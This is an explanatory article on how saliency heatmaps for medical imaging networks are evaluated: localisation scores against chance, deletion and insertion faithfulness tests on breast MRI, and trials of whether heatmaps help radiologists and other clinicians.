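Their first measure, Relevance Rank Accuracy, takes as many of the map's brightest pixels as the expert's outline contains and counts the share that falls inside it. Their own measure, Dual-Polarity Precision, also uses the signs:

precision = ½ · (share of positive attribution inside the outline + share of negative attribution outside it)

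Cedro and Chlebus made 90 statistical comparisons between networks of the same family but different sizes. They found no significant difference in 48, and a smaller network matched or beat the largest in 31. The largest network came first in only 11 (12%). Most of the significant differences were small. Pretraining did not help consistently either. Out of 60 comparisons, it led to better scores in 15 and equal or worse scores in another 15.

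The scores mean more next to those of a map without any information. A random ranking puts its top pixels inside the outline in proportion to the outline's share of the image. For Grad-CAM, which has no negative values, the second half of the precision formula is zero, so a uniform map scores half of that share. The table derives both chance levels from the average size of the outlines:

| | COVID-19 X-rays | Pneumothorax X-rays | Pets |
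|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the image inside the outline | 18.1% | 1.4% | 29.7% |
| Rank accuracy of a random map | 0.181 | 0.014 | 0.297 |
| Rank accuracy, all networks and methods | 0.195–0.377 | 0.009–0.033 | 0.293–0.458 |
| Precision of a uniform Grad-CAM map | 0.09 | 0.007 | 0.15 |
| Precision of the Grad-CAM maps | 0.097–0.149 | 0.007–0.010 | 0.155–0.225 |

Many of these maps were barely better than chance. Cedro and Chlebus give zero as the baseline for Grad-CAM's precision, which makes its results look better than they are. On the pneumothorax images, the networks reached AUCs of 0.77 to 0.87, yet hardly any map located the disease. We can't learn much from comparing large and small networks on these images, because none of them produced well-placed maps.

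The three methods based on pixel gradients had precisions between 0.495 and 0.504 on every data set. A random map of positive and negative values scores 0.5 whatever the size of the outline. The plain gradient's result was predictable because the precision formula counts a dark pixel with a negative derivative as evidence against the disease, even if its darkness supports the diagnosis.

The small size of the target explains part of the failure on pneumothorax. The average outline contains 709 pixels, while one cell of a ResNet's last feature maps covers 1,024, so Grad-CAM could not have traced it. But plain gradients give a value for each pixel, and their best rank accuracy was also only 0.033. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may have relied on something outside the outlines.

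### A faithful map can miss the disease

Suppose a network recognises pneumothorax by the tube that doctors insert to drain the air. It would have a high AUC if many patients in the data set had already been treated. A faithful heatmap would mark the tube and score zero against the radiologist's outline, while a heatmap that wrongly marked the trapped air would get a perfect score.

| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
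|---|---|---|
| Network relies on the trapped air | Marks the air | May miss the air |
| Network relies on the tube | Misses the air | May mark the air or miss it |

A map can therefore miss the disease because of the network, the explanation method or both. Saporta and colleagues say this of their own results and conclude that it is difficult, if not impossible, to tell which is at fault. They worry most that someone will reject a sound network because of a bad heatmap. The table also includes the opposite danger, where a map highlights the disease and so hides the network's reliance on the tube. This needn't be a rare coincidence, because a lesion with strong edges can attract a heatmap regardless of what the network uses.

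The outline may also leave out valid evidence. A large pneumothorax can push the heart and windpipe to the other side of the chest. A network could legitimately use this shift to make the diagnosis, but a faithful map would again score badly. Cedro and Chlebus acknowledge that their outlines may not contain every cue relevant to a diagnosis.

### Deletion and insertion

To find out what a network relied on, one has to change the image and observe the response. The deletion test does this systematically:

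1. Divide the image into patches and rank them by their brightness in the heatmap.
2. Run the original image through the network and record its confidence in the class.
3. Replace the highest-ranked patches with a filler, such as black, and record the confidence again.
4. Continue down the ranking until only filler is left.
5. Plot the confidence against the share of the image removed, and measure the area under the curve.

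A smaller area is better, because confidence should fall quickly if the map ranked the important patches first. The insertion test starts with only filler and restores the highest-ranked patches first, so a larger area is better.

The two tests can disagree. Imagine a scan with four patches, of which A and B each show a tumour and C and D show healthy tissue. The network's confidence in "malignant" is 0.9 if it can see at least one tumour and 0.1 otherwise. Two heatmaps rank the patches differently:

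| Ranking | Confidence during deletion | Area | Confidence during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A, C, B, D | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8 |

Insertion measures whether the marked patches are sufficient for the prediction, and patch A is sufficient by itself. Deletion measures whether they are necessary, so the second map scores worse because it ranks healthy tissue above the other tumour. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* defines a combined score, a weighted average of sufficiency and necessity, but someone still has to choose the weights.

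### How the test changes the ranking on breast scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined how much the results of faithfulness tests depend on the tests' design. They trained a vision transformer to sort MRI scans of single breasts into three classes: no lesion, benign and malignant. It correctly classified 57% of the 116 test scans, with an AUC of 0.81 for malignant ones. A weak classifier still suits this experiment, because a faithful heatmap should reflect what the network does even when its answer is wrong.

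The study compared seven explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and several that use the transformer's attention weights. One of these, Gradient Attention Rollout, combines the attention weights of successive layers with gradients for the chosen class. The study removed 5% of each scan at a time and repeated the deletion test with four ways of removing a patch. Three replaced the patch with black, white, or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, makes the transformer skip the patch.

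These are the areas under the deletion curve for three of the methods and for a random ranking, where lower is better:

| Ranking | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

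When patches were replaced with black, HiResCAM did slightly worse than a random order, and even the best method was barely better than random. HiResCAM clearly beat the random order with attention masking. The black and white fillers lay far outside the range of values in the scans and probably disrupted the network so much that its confidence fell sharply whichever patches were replaced first.

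Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled choice because it adds no artificial values. Convolutional networks can't use it because they need a value at every position. A scan with missing patches may also be unfamiliar to a transformer trained on complete ones, so attention masking reduces the problem but may not remove it. Retraining on the damaged images would make them familiar, but the test would then measure a different network.

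Which of the two leading methods scored better also depended on the test. Grad-CAM was slightly better at insertion (0.637 against 0.621), while Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly better on the first 30% of the deletion curve (0.110 against 0.117). The confidence intervals overlapped in both cases, so with 116 scans the differences may be due to chance.

Comparisons can also be unfair when some maps explain one class and others are the same for every class. The deletion test tracks confidence in a single class, which gives class-specific maps an advantage over plain attention weights, which don't depend on the class. To remove this advantage, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient-based map over the three classes, using absolute gradients so that evidence for one class would not be lost. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the 0.512 for a random order.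 Gradient Attention Rollout rose from 0.336 to 0.409, about the same as ordinary attention rollout at 0.413.

They infer that part of the advantage of gradient-based methods comes from class information. Using absolute gradients may also account for some of the loss. The advantage is unfair only if the aim is to compare how the methods work, since a doctor who asks why the network answered "malignant" needs a map for that class.

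The maps' appearance was a poor indicator of the methods' scores. On a malignant scan, all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion, even though the methods' deletion scores differed widely. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had nearly the same overall scores but produced noticeably different maps on a scan without a lesion.

### The case for checking location

A deletion score is an average over many test images, so it does little to help a doctor judge one scan. But the doctor can see where the heatmap lies. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, an article about the Saporta study, describes this as the purpose of heatmaps, which could help physicians see whether a model focuses on the same areas as they do.

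Some evidence suggests that a heatmap's location is informative. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* examined four algorithms that diagnose polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. All four were more accurate when the heatmap covered more of the polyp, and the study advises doctors to aim for images where it covers as much of the polyp as possible. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's overlap with the outlines tended to be higher when the network was more confident, though the rank correlation over all findings was only 0.285.

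A misplaced heatmap can thus serve as a warning even if nobody has shown that it is faithful, as long as misplaced maps tend to accompany wrong answers. Developers can measure this for each system. But a well-placed map is weak reassurance, because a network that mistakes a benign polyp for a dangerous one may well have based its answer on the polyp, and its heatmap would then cover the right spot.

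### Trials with radiologists

A randomised experiment can test directly whether heatmaps help doctors. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, asked radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. Every radiologist saw a score from an AI system that detected five of the seven, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap.

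The 113 radiologists each assessed 50 images, and the group with heatmaps performed 4.7 percentage points better (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). In a parallel experiment, factory workers inspecting circuit boards gained 7.7 points. The hypotheses were on record before the experiments began, which makes selective reporting less likely.

The gain for radiologists is modest. Detecting one more of the seven positive images raises balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on images with and without lesions, by about 7 points. The trial also doesn't establish why the heatmaps helped. Senoner and colleagues argue that heatmaps let experts follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. But lung lesions are small and easy to overlook, and a heatmap also shows a radiologist where to look again. Markers from a separate lesion detector might have helped just as much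 without explaining the AI's score. A third group given such markers would have separated the two explanations.

Other studies found less benefit. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes the surgeons made after seeing the explanations were wrong. In another, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses.

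Many studies can't isolate the effect of a heatmap. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% when Grad-CAM maps accompanied the scans, but they had already read the same scans once without the maps, so some of the improvement may have come from the second reading. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 of the 51 studies in their review as having a high risk of bias, and the median study had only ten clinicians.

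Explanations raise trust more reliably than they improve safety. In the review, 24 of the 33 studies that directly measured trust or confidence reported an increase. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong answers; two found a benefit and two found harm. The review discusses a larger experiment separately because people had designed its heatmaps by hand. Across 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, those heatmaps did not reduce reliance on incorrect suggestions.

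Trust can also fall when clinicians see an AI make mistakes. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 radiographers and students saw X-rays of arms and hands, then Grad-CAM maps, then the AI's diagnoses. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback improved accuracy, except on examinations where the AI was wrong and, for students, those where disease was present. Participants' trust declined during the study, which was reasonable given how often the AI was wrong. Because everyone saw both the heatmaps and the diagnoses, the decline can't be attributed to the heatmaps alone.

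Ideally, an explanation would raise confidence when the AI is right and lower it when the AI is wrong. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of diagnosing genetic syndromes from face photographs, reports this pattern. When the AI was right, average confidence rose by 0.409 among participants who saw explanations and by 0.296 among those who saw only its predictions. When it was wrong, average confidence fell by 0.154 with explanations and by 0.056 without them. The standard errors were large, and according to the paper, more participants are needed to confirm the difference.
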